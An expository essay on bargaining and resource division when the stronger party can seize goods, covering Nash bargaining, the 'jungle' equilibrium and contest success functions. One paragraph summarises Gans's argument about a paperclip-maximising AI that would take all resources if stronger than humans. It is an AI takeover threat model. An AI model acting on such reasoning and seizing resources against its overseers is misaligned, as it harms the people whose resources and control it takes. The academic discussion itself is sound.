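# Bargaining between agents of unequal power when one can seize resources

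## The bargaining problem when ownership is not secure

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from working together. The parties may be a buyer and a seller, a union and an employer, or two governments. In most models, each party starts out owning something and keeps it if the talks fail. Somebody has to protect that ownership, usually a court or a police force. Where nobody does, a party that is strong enough can take what it wants without a deal, which also changes the terms it can get in a deal.

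Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set up the theory in the form economists still use. He deliberately left out seizure by dealing only with what he called "the simpler case", where neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, remarks that neoclassical economics has long assumed perfect and costless enforcement of property rights. This is hard to reconcile with its more basic assumption that people pursue their own interest, since a purely self-interested person would use force whenever it was profitable.

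Suppose a farmer can grow 10 sacks of grain alone, or 14 with help from a raider who lives nearby. How will the two divide the 14 sacks?

### Deals, disagreement and the surplus

A bargaining problem consists of a set of possible deals and a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they make no deal. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) represents the deals as points in the plane, with one coordinate per player, and calls the disagreement point the "status quo". The coordinates are utilities, numbers that express how much a person wants an outcome, on a scale where a gamble is worth the average of its possible results. We assume that the farmer and the raider are both risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average number of sacks they end up with. Sacks can then serve as utilities, and a three-in-four chance of 8 sacks is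 worth the same as 6 sacks for certain.

The farmer and the raider can agree on any division that adds up to 14 sacks or less. A division that uses all 14 is Pareto efficient, meaning neither can get more unless the other gets less. Giving 13 sacks to the farmer and 1 to the raider is efficient, and so is the reverse, so efficiency doesn't determine who gets what.

Suppose for now that a court protects the farmer's crop. Without a deal the farmer has 10 sacks and the raider has none. The surplus, meaning what a deal adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs, is 4. Nash's proposal, now known as the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal that maximises the product of the two gains over the disagreement point. Write f and r for the sacks that the farmer and the raider receive, and d for what each gets without a deal. The product is

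$$(f - d_f)(r - d_r).$$

When the parties can shift grain freely between them and the total V is fixed, the product is largest where the two gains are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus:

$$f = d_f + \tfrac{1}{2}(V - d_f - d_r).$$

With the court in place this gives the farmer 12 sacks and the raider 2. (The product there is 2 × 2 = 4. At 13 and 1 it is only 3.)

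A product looks like an odd thing to maximise, and Nash did not simply assume it. He derived it from a few conditions on what a solution should be like, which Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, puts in plain terms:

- Efficiency: no other deal would make both players better off.
- Symmetry: switching the labels on the players makes no difference.
- Invariance: the units in which we measure either player's utility make no difference.
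- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: striking out deals that the players would not have chosen anyway leaves their choice as it was.

To prove this, we rescale both utilities so that the disagreement point is at zero and the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No possible deal can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) could reach a product above 1. The set of deals therefore fits inside a square that treats the two players alike and has one edge on the line where the utilities add up to 2. If every point in the square were a possible deal, efficiency and symmetry would leave only (1, 1). By the independence condition, the answer is still (1, 1) after we remove the points that are not possible deals. Rasmusen points out that efficiency and symmetry alone are enough when two players with the same tastes divide a simple pie.

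In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter a handful of goods without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5. The gains are unequal because the goods can't be divided and the two have nothing else with which to even them out. Nash showed that with money, both would make the same money profit. He measures the gains from the state in which each keeps his own goods. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but Bill would have little reason to trade for it if he could simply take it.

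### Offers, refusals and empty threats

Nash's conditions describe the deal but not the haggling that leads to it. The other way to study bargaining is to model the haggling as a game, move by move. Game theorists call such a game non-cooperative when the parties cannot make binding agreements, as Mäler explained in *Award ceremony speech* at the 1994 economics prize. Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten shared that prize, and two of their ideas matter here.

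A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching, given what the others do. Bargaining games tend to have far too many of them. Suppose the farmer and the raider each write down a demand, and they fall back on the disagreement point if the demands add up to more than 14. Demands of 12 and 2 are an equilibrium, since either player would lose by asking for more or less. The same is true of 13 and 1, or 10.5 and 3.5.

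Selten's idea of subgame perfection reduces the number of equilibria by requiring that a plan be worth carrying out at every stage, including the stages it was meant to prevent. Suppose the farmer swears to plough the crop under unless the raider works for half a sack. The oath works only if the raider believes it. But if the raider refuses, the farmer would rather keep the 10 sacks than destroy them, so the threat is not credible and the plan is not subgame perfect.

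Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, apply this test to the kind of haggling one sees in a bazaar. One player makes an offer. The other accepts it or refuses, and a player who refuses makes a counter-offer one period later. Waiting is costly: each player multiplies next period's payoff by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that whoever is making the offer keeps a share x of the surplus. The other player could refuse, become the one who makes the offer, and get x a period later, which is worth δx now. The offer must match this, so 1 − x = δx, and

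$$x = \frac{1}{1 + \delta}.$$

At δ = 0.9, the player who makes the first offer gets about 53 per cent. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and both shares approach one half. The game has only this one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the players agree at once. If one player is more patient, that player gets more.

Binmore and colleagues also describe a version in which the players do not mind delay, but every refusal carries a small risk that the talks collapse for good. As the risk shrinks, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution, with the disagreement point at what each player gets after a collapse. Two quite different arguments therefore lead to the same formula, which is a fair reason to use it, but both require specifying what happens when the talks collapse.

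### The same harvest without a court

If there is no court and the farmer and the raider fail to agree, they fight over the 10 sacks that the farmer can grow alone. The fight destroys 2 sacks, and the raider wins the other 8 with probability 0.75. Fighting is therefore worth 0.75 × 8 = 6 sacks to the raider and 2 to the farmer, and these figures are the new disagreement point. A deal still produces 14 sacks, so the surplus is 14 − 8 = 6, and each of them gets half of it.

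| | A court protects the crop | The raider can seize it |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point (farmer, raider) | 10 and 0 | 2 and 6 |
| Surplus | 4 | 6 |
| Deal (farmer, raider) | 12 and 2 | 5 and 9 |

The harvest and the rule for dividing it are the same in both columns. Only the disagreement point differs, and as a result the raider gets 7 more sacks and the farmer 7 fewer.

Those 7 sacks are tribute, which the farmer hands over to avoid being attacked. Suppose the raider gave no help, so that there were only 10 sacks to divide. The two would still bargain, because a fight would destroy 2 sacks, and by the same rule the farmer would keep 3 and hand over 7. The raider's help adds 4 sacks to the harvest, and each party gets 2 of them. The raider earns those 2 sacks for helping with or without a court.

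The raider's threat to attack also passes Selten's test, unlike the farmer's oath to plough the crop under. If the farmer refuses the deal, the raider can go home with nothing or fight for an average of 6 sacks. Once attacked, the farmer does better to resist and expect 2 sacks than to give everything up, so neither of them is bluffing. The farmer therefore has good reason to sign, since the deal gives him 5 sacks rather than 2, although he could have grown 10 alone. The deal uses all 14 sacks, so any objection to it must rest on something other than waste.

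The result does not hang on Nash's rule in particular. Skaperdas works through a contest with the same structure, in which a fraction φ of the total survives a fight and a party wins with probability p. All the symmetric bargaining solutions, he reports, then give that party the share

$$\varphi p + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \varphi).$$

Here a failure to agree leaves 8 sacks out of a possible 14, so φ is 8/14 and the raider's share is 9/14. Strength counts for less when a fight would destroy more, because φ is smaller and the deal is closer to an equal split. If a fight would destroy the whole crop, the farmer and the raider would get 7 sacks each, whatever their odds of winning. Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, use the same construction for lawsuits, strikes and wars. They take what each side expects from open conflict as the disagreement point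 and divide the gain from agreement equally.

Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail: an outside event may cut them short, they may go on forever, or one party may leave for something better. The option to leave affects the terms only if it is worth more to that party than the deal it would otherwise get. In that case, the other party raises its offer just enough to match.

Suppose the farmer can live off the 10 sacks while the talks last, and a fight starts only if the raider chooses to break off talks and attack. Endless talks would leave the farmer with 10 sacks and the raider with 0, so haggling alone would give the farmer 12 and the raider 2. But an attack is worth 6 sacks to the raider, so the farmer offers 6 and keeps 8. The farmer gets 5 and the raider 9 only if every refusal carries some risk that fighting breaks out, even when nobody has decided to attack.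 That assumption seems reasonable for armed people quarrelling over food, but it moves 3 sacks from the farmer to the raider.

### What the example leaves open

The example takes the disagreement point of 0.75 and 2 sacks as given, but in practice the parties try to change it. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, note that the usual theory holds both the disagreement point and the set of possible deals fixed, whereas spending on weapons shifts the disagreement point and shrinks the set of deals. Threats can also move the disagreement point, and Nash (1953) extended his own theory to cover them in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Philosophers also dispute whether bargaining should start from 10 and 0 or from 2 and 6. An analysis should therefore first establish what sets the disagreement point.

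People sometimes fight even when a deal would leave both sides better off. Any division of the 14 sacks that gives the farmer more than 2 and the raider more than 6 is better for both than a fight. Schaller and Skaperdas find that a large enough gap in strength can make the stronger side prefer conflict from the start, even when both sides know everything about each other.

A deal also may not last. Once the raider has carried off 9 sacks, the farmer's remaining 5 are as easy to attack as the original 10 were. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word", and thought that promises bind only through fear of the consequences of breaking them.

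Hobbes wrote that anyone who plants or builds where no common power keeps order can expect others to join forces and take the fruit of the work. In that condition there is "no mine and thine distinct", and people have what they can get for as long as they can keep it. But he also assumed that people are roughly equal in strength, because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting or by joining with others. His solution depends on this assumption. He asks people to give up their claim to everything on equal terms, each content with as much liberty as they would allow the rest, and people accept equal terms more easily when they can expect no better from a fight.

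In the example, Hobbes's assumption means that each party has a one-half probability of winning a fight. Fighting is then worth 4 sacks to each, and they divide the harvest 7 and 7. If the raider is stronger and wins with probability 0.75, the farmer's share falls to 5 sacks. If the raider is certain to win, it falls to 3. If the fight also destroys nothing, the disagreement point is 0 for the farmer and 10 for the raider, and they agree on 2 and 12, the reverse of the division under the court.

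## Seizure that costs nothing: allocation by rank of strength

Suppose the raider is certain to win, a fight destroys nothing, and the raider can do nothing to increase the farmer's 10 sacks. A deal then creates no surplus, so the two have nothing to bargain over. Who gets what depends only on who is stronger and how much the stronger one wants. If the raider can eat only 6 sacks, the farmer keeps 4.

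*Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models a whole economy for this case. It stays as close as possible to the textbook model of a market, which takes as given a stock of goods, people's tastes, and who owns what at the start. The "jungle" has the same goods and tastes but replaces initial ownership with a ranking of people by strength.

### The strongest chooses first

Everyone in the jungle knows the strength ranking, which has no ties. A stronger person can take anything that a weaker one holds. Taking uses up no resources, because the weaker person can see how a fight would end and gives way. Nobody forms alliances. Strength can be physical, but Piccione and Rubinstein also have in mind seniority, which decides who parks where in an office car park, and the power to persuade people to act against their own interest.

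There is one more assumption, and a good deal hangs on it. Each person can consume only a limited amount. Write $X^i$ for the set of bundles of goods that person i is able to consume, $z^i$ for what i holds, and $z^0$ for whatever nobody holds. An allocation is a jungle equilibrium if no person i can find a bundle y in $X^i$ that i likes better than $z^i$ and that satisfies

$$y \le z^i + z^0 \quad \text{or} \quad y \le z^i + z^j$$

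for some weaker person j. In words, nobody wants anything more that is lying around unclaimed or that a weaker person has.

To show that such an allocation always exists, Piccione and Rubinstein construct one. The strongest person takes the best bundle he can consume from the whole stock. The second strongest does the same with what is left, and so on down the ranking. Afterwards, nobody wants to take from anyone weaker, because each person could already have chosen the goods that weaker people now hold. Economists call this procedure serial dictatorship.

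For example, three neighbours, Ada, Ben and Cleo, have three houses between them: one by the river, one in the wood and one on the hill. Each can live in only one. Ada is the strongest and Cleo the weakest.

| | Likes, in order | House in the jungle | House at the start of trade | House after trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | river, hill, wood | river | wood | river |
| Ben | river, wood, hill | wood | hill | hill |
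| Cleo | wood, river, hill | hill | river | wood |

Ada takes the river house. Ben would have liked it too, but can't get it from Ada and takes the wood house. Cleo gets the hill, which is her last choice. (The last two columns belong to a market, which comes below.)

This outcome is Pareto efficient. Suppose some rearrangement made somebody better off and nobody worse off. The strongest person who moves must get his new house from somebody weaker, because everyone stronger stays put. He must also prefer the new house, because the rearrangement makes nobody worse off and nobody is indifferent between two houses. But then he would already have taken it, so no such rearrangement is possible. A similar argument shows that the equilibrium is unique. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) gives both proofs for houses.

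With goods that people can divide, like grain or cloth, proving that the allocation is unique requires extra assumptions, because the definition lets a person rob only one victim at a time. Someone might need to take a little from each of several people to be better off. Piccione and Rubinstein rule this out by assuming that more is always better, that people prefer mixtures to extremes, and that their tastes have no kinks. Then, if a large change would make a person better off, so would a small swap of one good for another, and a single victim (or the unclaimed pile) can supply the good they gain.

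### An efficiency theorem as satire

Suppose instead that the neighbours have property rights, so nobody may take a house without the owner's consent. Ada starts with the wood house, Ben with the hill house and Cleo with the river house. Ada and Cleo want each other's houses, so they swap. Neither wants Ben's house, so he keeps it. This allocation is a market equilibrium if the river and wood houses have the same price and the hill house a lower one. It is efficient, like the jungle outcome, but Cleo now has the wood house and Ben the hill house, whereas in the jungle it was the other way round.

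Textbooks emphasise two theorems about competitive markets. The first is that the outcome is efficient. The second is that, under suitable assumptions, a government can bring about any efficient outcome by reassigning property and then letting people trade. The first has a counterpart in the jungle, where the equilibrium is also efficient. For houses, the second does too, since every efficient assignment is the jungle equilibrium for some ranking of strength. Richter and Rubinstein prove this by noting that in an efficient assignment at least one person must have his favourite house. (If nobody did, we could start with anyone, go to whoever holds his favourite house, then to whoever holds that person's favourite, and so on. The chain would eventually loop, and everyone in the loop would gain by passing houses along it.) They rank the person with his favourite house strongest, set him and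 the house aside, and repeat the argument with the rest. The second result fails for divisible goods, because there are infinitely many efficient allocations but only finitely many rankings of strength, such as six for three people.

Piccione and Rubinstein also give an example in which a market allocates houses by wealth just as a jungle allocates them by strength. A chief owns all the houses and cares only for gold, while merchants own different amounts of gold and care only for houses. In any market equilibrium, the richest merchant gets his favourite house, the next richest gets his favourite of the rest, and so on. In a jungle where the merchants rank in the same order by strength as by wealth, and the chief is the weakest of all, each merchant gets the same house.

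Piccione and Rubinstein give slightly different accounts of the paper's purpose in separate closing comments. Piccione stresses how much one can analyse when power determines the allocation. Rubinstein calls the paper a rhetorical exercise, meant to bring out the message that students of microeconomics absorb without noticing. When he lectures on it, he asks the audience to imagine a first class at the University of the Jungle. He later wrote that class out in *The Jungle Tale and the Market Tale*, a chapter of his book *Economic Fables*, next to a matching first class on markets. In the fable, the jungle students are admitted for their marksmanship and push-ups, and they learn that "an iron hand – not an invisible one" leads to an efficient result with no need for government.

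Rubinstein also responds to the usual arguments for markets. He points out that the jungle rewards people for becoming strong, much as markets reward them for producing things, and that strength is useful to a society with enemies. The jungle also avoids the waste of fighting when everyone knows who would win. He says he isn't recommending the jungle. He thinks the appeal of either system depends on how people came by the wealth or strength they brought into it.

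This is a fair criticism of praising markets for efficiency alone, because efficiency is a weak standard. An outcome in which one person holds everything, and wants all of it, meets it too. But trade, unlike the jungle, leaves nobody worse off than at the start. Cleo starts with the river house and trades up to the wood, while in the jungle she ends up on the hill. This counts in the market's favour only if Cleo's claim to the river house was worth respecting in the first place, and the market model takes that claim as given.

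### If the strongest never has enough

Without the limit on consumption, the strongest person takes everything, and Piccione and Rubinstein concede that the model would then be uninteresting. They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, and that the endless desire for wealth is a desire for status or influence, which ordinary market models also leave out. The limit could also be read as the most that a person can guard. But someone who can't guard more still wants more, so under this reading the efficiency result no longer holds in general.

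An early application to AI is *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018), first circulated in 2017. Gans imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, with no limit on the resources it can use. If it is stronger than every human, it takes all the resources. But Gans argued that it might choose to stay weak. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that to gain strength it must switch on one whose goal is power. That second AI would be stronger and would take the first one's resources, so the first never switches it on. Gans granted that the argument fails if an AI can make itself stronger while keeping its original goal. The argument also depends on the jungle's rule that any edge in strength, however small, is enough to take everything.

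### If the strong are indifferent

The efficiency proof assumed that nobody is indifferent between houses. Suppose Ada likes two houses equally and Ben strongly prefers one of them. Ada may settle in the one Ben wants, and nothing in the jungle makes her move.

Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017), in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, found several versions of this problem when they relaxed the assumptions about tastes. In the simplest, a strong person has no shoes, one weaker person has a left shoe and another has a right shoe. A single shoe is useless, so a strong person who may rob only one victim has no reason to rob anyone, and the arrangement is an equilibrium even though nobody can use the shoes. This version disappears if the strong can take from several people at once, because the equilibria are then exactly the allocations that come from letting the strongest choose first.

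The other two cases survive that repair:

- There are two left shoes and one right shoe. The strong person takes a pair and may also hang on to the spare left shoe, which is worth nothing to him but something to the weaker person. Only a gift would put this right.
- There is one apple and one pear. The strong person can eat one fruit's worth in total and doesn't care which, while the weaker person likes a mixture. If the strong person takes the whole apple, the weaker one's utility from the pear is 1. If they swapped half of one for half of the other, it would be about 1.41, and the strong person would be just as well off. This takes a trade.

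In neither case does the strong person have anything to gain by giving or trading. Houba and colleagues say that the second kind of case arises only for special tastes, and they leave open why the strong would oblige. (Houba and Luttens (2025), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box*, went on to study coercion and voluntary exchange together.)

Inefficiency is more common when goods must be produced. Piccione points out that there may be several ways to produce what the strongest person wants, some of which leave much less for everyone else. The strongest person has no reason to choose one that leaves more for others. The jungle is therefore efficient only when the strong are kind or happen to care about every difference that matters to the weak.

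Sometimes there is no equilibrium. Richter and Rubinstein put three houses in a circle and let a stronger person force a weaker one to swap. The strongest person wants to live just clockwise of the second strongest, who wants to live just clockwise of the strongest. Only one of them can be satisfied at a time, and the other then takes the house they want from the weakest person, so the swapping never ends. Equilibrium can also fail when strength is cyclic. Suppose one person beats a second on agility and speed, the second beats a third on speed and strength, and the third beats the first on agility and strength. If all three want the same house, one of the others can always force out whoever lives there.

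### Chance and good reasons

In the jungle described so far, everyone knows who would win a struggle. *From Jungle to Civilized Economy* (Schwarz, 2019) makes the outcome partly a matter of chance. The resulting division of goods follows the Talmud rule, an ancient way of settling claims that add up to more than there is. For example, if one person claims a whole garment and another claims half, the second has conceded half to the first. They split the disputed half equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter.

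Schwarz finds that this division is inefficient, which gives people a reason to trade. In the original jungle equilibrium, by contrast, no further trade would benefit both sides. The division can serve as the starting point of a stable market. *From Jungle to Civilized Economy* concludes that an orderly economy could grow out of Hobbes's state of nature without a social contract or a regulator.

People who take things also tend to want a reason for doing so. *Equilibrium in a Civilized Jungle* (Rubinstein and Yıldız, 2021) adds a list of criteria that a society accepts as reasons. To hold a house, a person must rank first on at least one criterion among everyone who wants it. If several people meet this test, the strongest of them gets the house.

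With only one criterion, strength stops mattering, and people choose in the order that criterion gives. If "because I am Ada" counts as a reason, everyone always has a reason, and the plain jungle returns. Problems can arise between these extremes. Suppose the three neighbours accept two reasons, length of residence and size of family. Ben has lived there longest, followed by Ada and then Cleo. Cleo has the largest family, followed by Ada and then Ben.

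In the plain jungle, Ada has the river house. She can't justify keeping it, because Ben and Cleo both want it and Ben beats her on one criterion and Cleo on the other. Suppose instead that Ben gets the river house and Cleo the wood, their favorites. Now only Ada envies Ben. Her larger family justifies taking the house from him, and she is stronger, so she takes it. The other four assignments also fail, so there is no equilibrium.

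The problem is that strength and reasons don't always match. Rubinstein and Yıldız show that the plain jungle outcome still holds if every person has some criterion on which he beats everyone weaker than himself. Ada has no such criterion. When the condition fails, except in a special case, there are some tastes for which no efficient equilibrium exists. Requiring the strong to justify themselves can therefore make a society lose the efficiency that the plain jungle had.

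### Choosing an occupation before knowing one's rank

These models all take the goods as given, but in *The Market and the Jungle*, Carbajal, Gallardo and Martinelli (2026) ask which occupations people would choose under each system. In both, people choose occupations first. In the jungle, they then learn their rank by a fair lottery, while in the market they trade at prices and a public authority enforces payment. Nobody enforces payment in the jungle, so money doesn't change hands there.

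If people had the same occupations in both systems, the sum of their valuations would be at least as large in the market as in the jungle. Both outcomes are efficient if everyone's money is held fixed, but only the market maximizes that sum. In one of the paper's examples, two identical people can each have a payoff of 3 without any trade. In one jungle equilibrium, the stronger takes goods from the weaker and ends up with 4, while the weaker ends up with 0, so the total falls from 6 to 4. Both would be better off if the weaker person paid the stronger one 2 to leave the goods alone, but the jungle has no way to enforce such a deal.

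Each person's expected payoff there is 2. In the example's two other jungle equilibria, the two people specialise in different goods and each has an expected payoff of 2.5. In the market each gets between 3 and 3.5, depending on how far they specialise.

People will not generally choose the same occupations in both systems, though, and then the market is sure to do at least as well in total only under two conditions. Every occupation open to people in the jungle must also be open to them in the market, and no single person may be able to shift prices by changing occupation. Carbajal and colleagues break the difference down as follows:

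$$\text{market} - \text{jungle} = L_J + C - L_M.$$

$L_J$ and $L_M$ are the losses in the jungle and the market from people choosing the wrong occupations, and $C$ is the jungle's loss from forced trade. Together, the two conditions make $L_M$ zero. Since $L_J$ and $C$ can't be negative, the market does at least as well as the jungle.

When the second condition fails, $L_M$ can be large. Suppose a village needs a second mill, but the mill would push the price of flour so low that nobody wants to run it. If these losses exceed $L_J + C$, the jungle does better in total. When the first condition fails, because law, stigma or force shuts people out of some occupations, those people may do better in a jungle that lets them in. The paper offers both failures as reasons why coercive orders persist alongside markets.

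A stronger result holds for identical people who all choose the same occupation in the jungle. Each does at least as well in the market, even if prices can be manipulated, because anyone can decline to trade. In the jungle, each person takes as much as they lose on average, but this still lowers their expected well-being because people value what they lose more than the same amount gained.

The comparison favors the jungle in one respect. It assumes that seizing goods uses no resources and that a lottery sets people's rank regardless of what they do, so nobody farms less to train for fighting.

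## Seizure that costs effort: production, arming and what makes an agent strong

Fighting uses up time and materials that could have produced something. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, the UCLA economist Jack Hirshleifer says people make a living mainly by producing goods to exchange or by grabbing what others have produced. He did much to start the study of this choice, though Trygve Haavelmo had modelled it in 1954, when few economists noticed. Strength is a fixed rank in the jungle, but when people can choose between producing and grabbing, it depends on how much effort each person puts into arming, and therefore on what else they could have done with that effort.

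### How arms become chances of winning

A contest success function is a formula that turns the two sides' fighting efforts into their chances of winning. Write G₁ and G₂ for the arms each side has. The most common formula is the ratio form:

$$p_1 = \frac{G_1^m}{G_1^m + G_2^m}, \qquad p_2 = 1 - p_1.$$

The number m, the decisiveness of the conflict, measures how strongly an advantage in arms raises the chance of winning. A side with twice its opponent's arms wins 59 per cent of the time if m is 0.5, 67 per cent if m is 1, and 94 per cent if m is 4. As m grows without limit, the side with more arms becomes certain to win, however small its lead. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the standard Lanchester equations of military combat are this extreme case. The jungle has the same rule, except that agents there don't have to spend effort to be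 strong.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, describe how to derive the ratio form from luck in battle. Each side's performance is its arms multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. For one family of probability distributions, the chances of winning exactly match the formula, and a higher m means luck matters less. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such functions from real conflicts, so the values of m below are illustrations.

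### Why the less productive side arms more

The farmer and the raider each have 12 months of labour. The farmer can grow 4 sacks of grain a month, and the raider only 1. Either can instead spend a month making one unit of arms. At the end of the year they fight, and the winner takes both crops. For simplicity, we assume the fight destroys nothing. Since neither minds risk, we can also read a side's chance of winning as its share of the grain if they settle without a fight.

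In general, let side i have $R_i$ months of labour and grow $\beta_i$ sacks a month. The total harvest is

$$B = \beta_1(R_1 - G_1) + \beta_2(R_2 - G_2),$$

and side i's payoff is $p_i B$. One more unit of arms raises the chance of winning but shrinks the harvest. At the best choice the gain and the loss are equal:

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial G_i}\, B = \beta_i\, p_i.$$

The left-hand side is the extra chance of winning times the harvest at stake. The right-hand side is the grain that the last unit of arms cost, which matters to side i only if it wins. With the ratio form, the slope $\partial p_i / \partial G_i$ equals $m p_1 p_2 / G_i$, so the two conditions become

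$$\beta_1 G_1 = m\, p_2 B \quad \text{and} \quad \beta_2 G_2 = m\, p_1 B.$$

We divide one by the other and use the fact that $p_2/p_1 = (G_2/G_1)^m$. This gives

$$\frac{G_2}{G_1} = \left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_2}\right)^{\frac{1}{m+1}}.$$

If side 1 (the farmer) is more productive, side 2 (the raider) has more arms. When m = 1 and the farmer is four times as productive as the raider, the raider has √4 = 2 times as many arms, and the farmer wins one time in three.

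| | Farmer | Raider |
|---|---|---|
| Months spent farming | 7 | 2 |
| Months spent arming | 5 | 10 |
| Sacks grown | 28 | 2 |
| Chance of winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average sacks received | 10 | 20 |
| Sacks if ownership were secure | 48 | 12 |

The raider is no better at fighting than the farmer, but gives up only 1 sack for each month spent arming, while the farmer gives up 4. Arming also halves the harvest, from a possible 60 sacks to 30. In this model, as long as both sides still do some farming, the harvest is always 1/(m + 1) of what it could be, so more decisive conflicts (higher m) waste more.

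If the farmer also grew only 1 sack a month, both would spend half the year arming and receive 6 sacks each. The farmer's greater skill therefore brings him 4 more sacks and the raider 14 more. Under some conditions, a producer can even lose by becoming more productive. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, cite Francisco Gonzalez, who showed that people may turn down a better technology, even if it is free, because it would weaken them in the struggle. They suggest the water mill as a possible case. The Romans had it by the first century AD, but it was not widely used until the eleventh.

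Other historical cases fit the basic result. Knights and lords lived better than the peasants who fed them. Skaperdas mentions that peoples from Central Asia repeatedly conquered settled countries, and that the medieval historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on such conquests. In his account, the conquerors grow soft too and fall to the next invaders.

### Where the link between productivity and weakness breaks down

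Skaperdas warns against taking this result literally. It holds only while both sides produce something. In the example, the raider already spends 10 months of the year on arms. If the farmer's productivity rises beyond about 5.8 times the raider's, the raider stops farming altogether and has no labour left to move into arms. The farmer's chance of winning then stays at 29 per cent however productive he becomes, and any further gain in productivity raises his income.

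Extra labour helps the farmer more. While both sides farm, who has more labour doesn't affect the odds. But if the farmer has 36 months of labour to the raider's 12, perhaps because he has a large family, the raider can't keep up and the odds are even. With 96 months, the farmer wins two times in three.

Labour also affects the odds when the two sides' work is complementary, so that each side's work is worth more when there is more of the other's, as when one side grows grain and the other mills it. A side with plenty of labour then adds little to the total with its last month of work, so it gives up little output by arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas report that in such cases, and also when people dislike risk, the side with more resources tends to be more powerful. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, states the inverse link in a way that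 is consistent with this. Other things being equal, an agent has less power the more a small increase in its resources would add to production.

The farmer may also be better at fighting. Skaperdas and Vaidya allow for this by giving one side's arms extra weight in the formula, to represent better military technology or favourable ground. With m = 1, a farmer who is four times as productive needs arms four times as effective to bring the odds back to even, provided both sides still farm. We can therefore infer little about power from a large advantage in one skill until we know the advantage in the other.

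### The paradox of power

Being twice as good as an opponent at both farming and fighting has the same effect as being equally skilled and having twice the labour. If the farmer can do 24 months' worth of work to the raider's 12, and m is 1, each makes 9 units of arms, which takes three eighths of the farmer's capacity and three quarters of the raider's. They have equal chances of winning and receive 9 sacks each.

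Poorer sides often improve their relative position in a conflict because they benefit from putting relatively more into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) named this tendency in *The Paradox of Power*, since one might expect the strong to grow stronger and the weak weaker. The richer side improves its relative position only when conflict is decisive enough. Hirshleifer used the paradox to explain political redistribution from rich to poor. In *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998) later tested the model in the laboratory.

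The table below compares the farmer's average income with the raider's in this model when the farmer is better at both tasks by the same factor.

| Farmer's advantage in both tasks | Income ratio if m = 1 | Income ratio if m = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 to 1 | 1.9 to 1 |
| 10 times | 2.3 to 1 | 15 to 1 |
| 100 times | 9 to 1 | 117 to 1 |

The raider puts everything into arms in every case except the first at m = 1. Against a farmer a hundred times as capable, the raider still wins one fight in ten at m = 1 and receives about 109 sacks on average, compared with 12 from farming in peace. At m = 4 the raider receives about 10 sacks. The farmer's arms take up about a tenth of his capacity at m = 1 and about a thirtieth at m = 4, so a very strong agent can dominate without giving up much production.

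In most kinds of fight, it is hard to believe that anyone would win one time in ten against an opponent a hundred times as capable. The paradox of power is a good reason to doubt that a modest advantage leads to dominance, but when the gap in capability is very large, whether the stronger agent dominates depends almost entirely on decisiveness.

### Ratios and differences

Another awkward implication of the ratio form is that a single knife wins everything against an unarmed opponent. If both sides were unarmed, either would gain by arming slightly, so this can't be an equilibrium. Nor can one side arm while the other submits in equilibrium. The armed side could always save resources by cutting its arms further and still win, but once its arms were few enough, the other side would do better to arm and fight.

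In his 1989 paper, Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms:

$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(G_2 - G_1)}}.$$

Here k measures decisiveness. In the ratio form, 10 units against 5 gives the same result as 100 against 50, while in the difference form it gives the same result as 100 against 95. The difference form also leaves an unarmed side some chance of winning or some share. Hirshleifer thought this reasonable because a victor has to find and carry off the spoils, which takes effort even when nobody resists.

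In two of his examples, the prize is fixed, each side pays for its own arms, and k is 0.04. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither side arms, because a first unit of arms costs 1 and would raise a side's expected winnings by about 1. They get 50 each. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, the side that values it more spends about 66 on arms. The other side spends nothing and submits, keeping about 7 per cent of the prize.

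Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suits a fight on an open battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. He recommended the difference form where the weaker side has places to hide, where information is poor, or where victors get tired and distracted. Unlike the ratio form, the difference form always makes extra arms most useful when the two sides are equally strong, as one side goes from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. Hirshleifer cites a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War that found roughly this pattern, with a small shift that its author attributed to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

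With the difference form, when the two sides value the prize almost equally and the stakes are high enough, there may be no equilibrium in which each chooses a definite amount of arms, and at least one has to randomise. Garfinkel and Skaperdas say economists use the difference form less for this reason. But convenience is a poor reason to prefer the ratio form when one agent is vastly stronger, because the choice of form largely determines whether the weaker agent in the model resists with everything it has or gives in.

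### Peace without property rights

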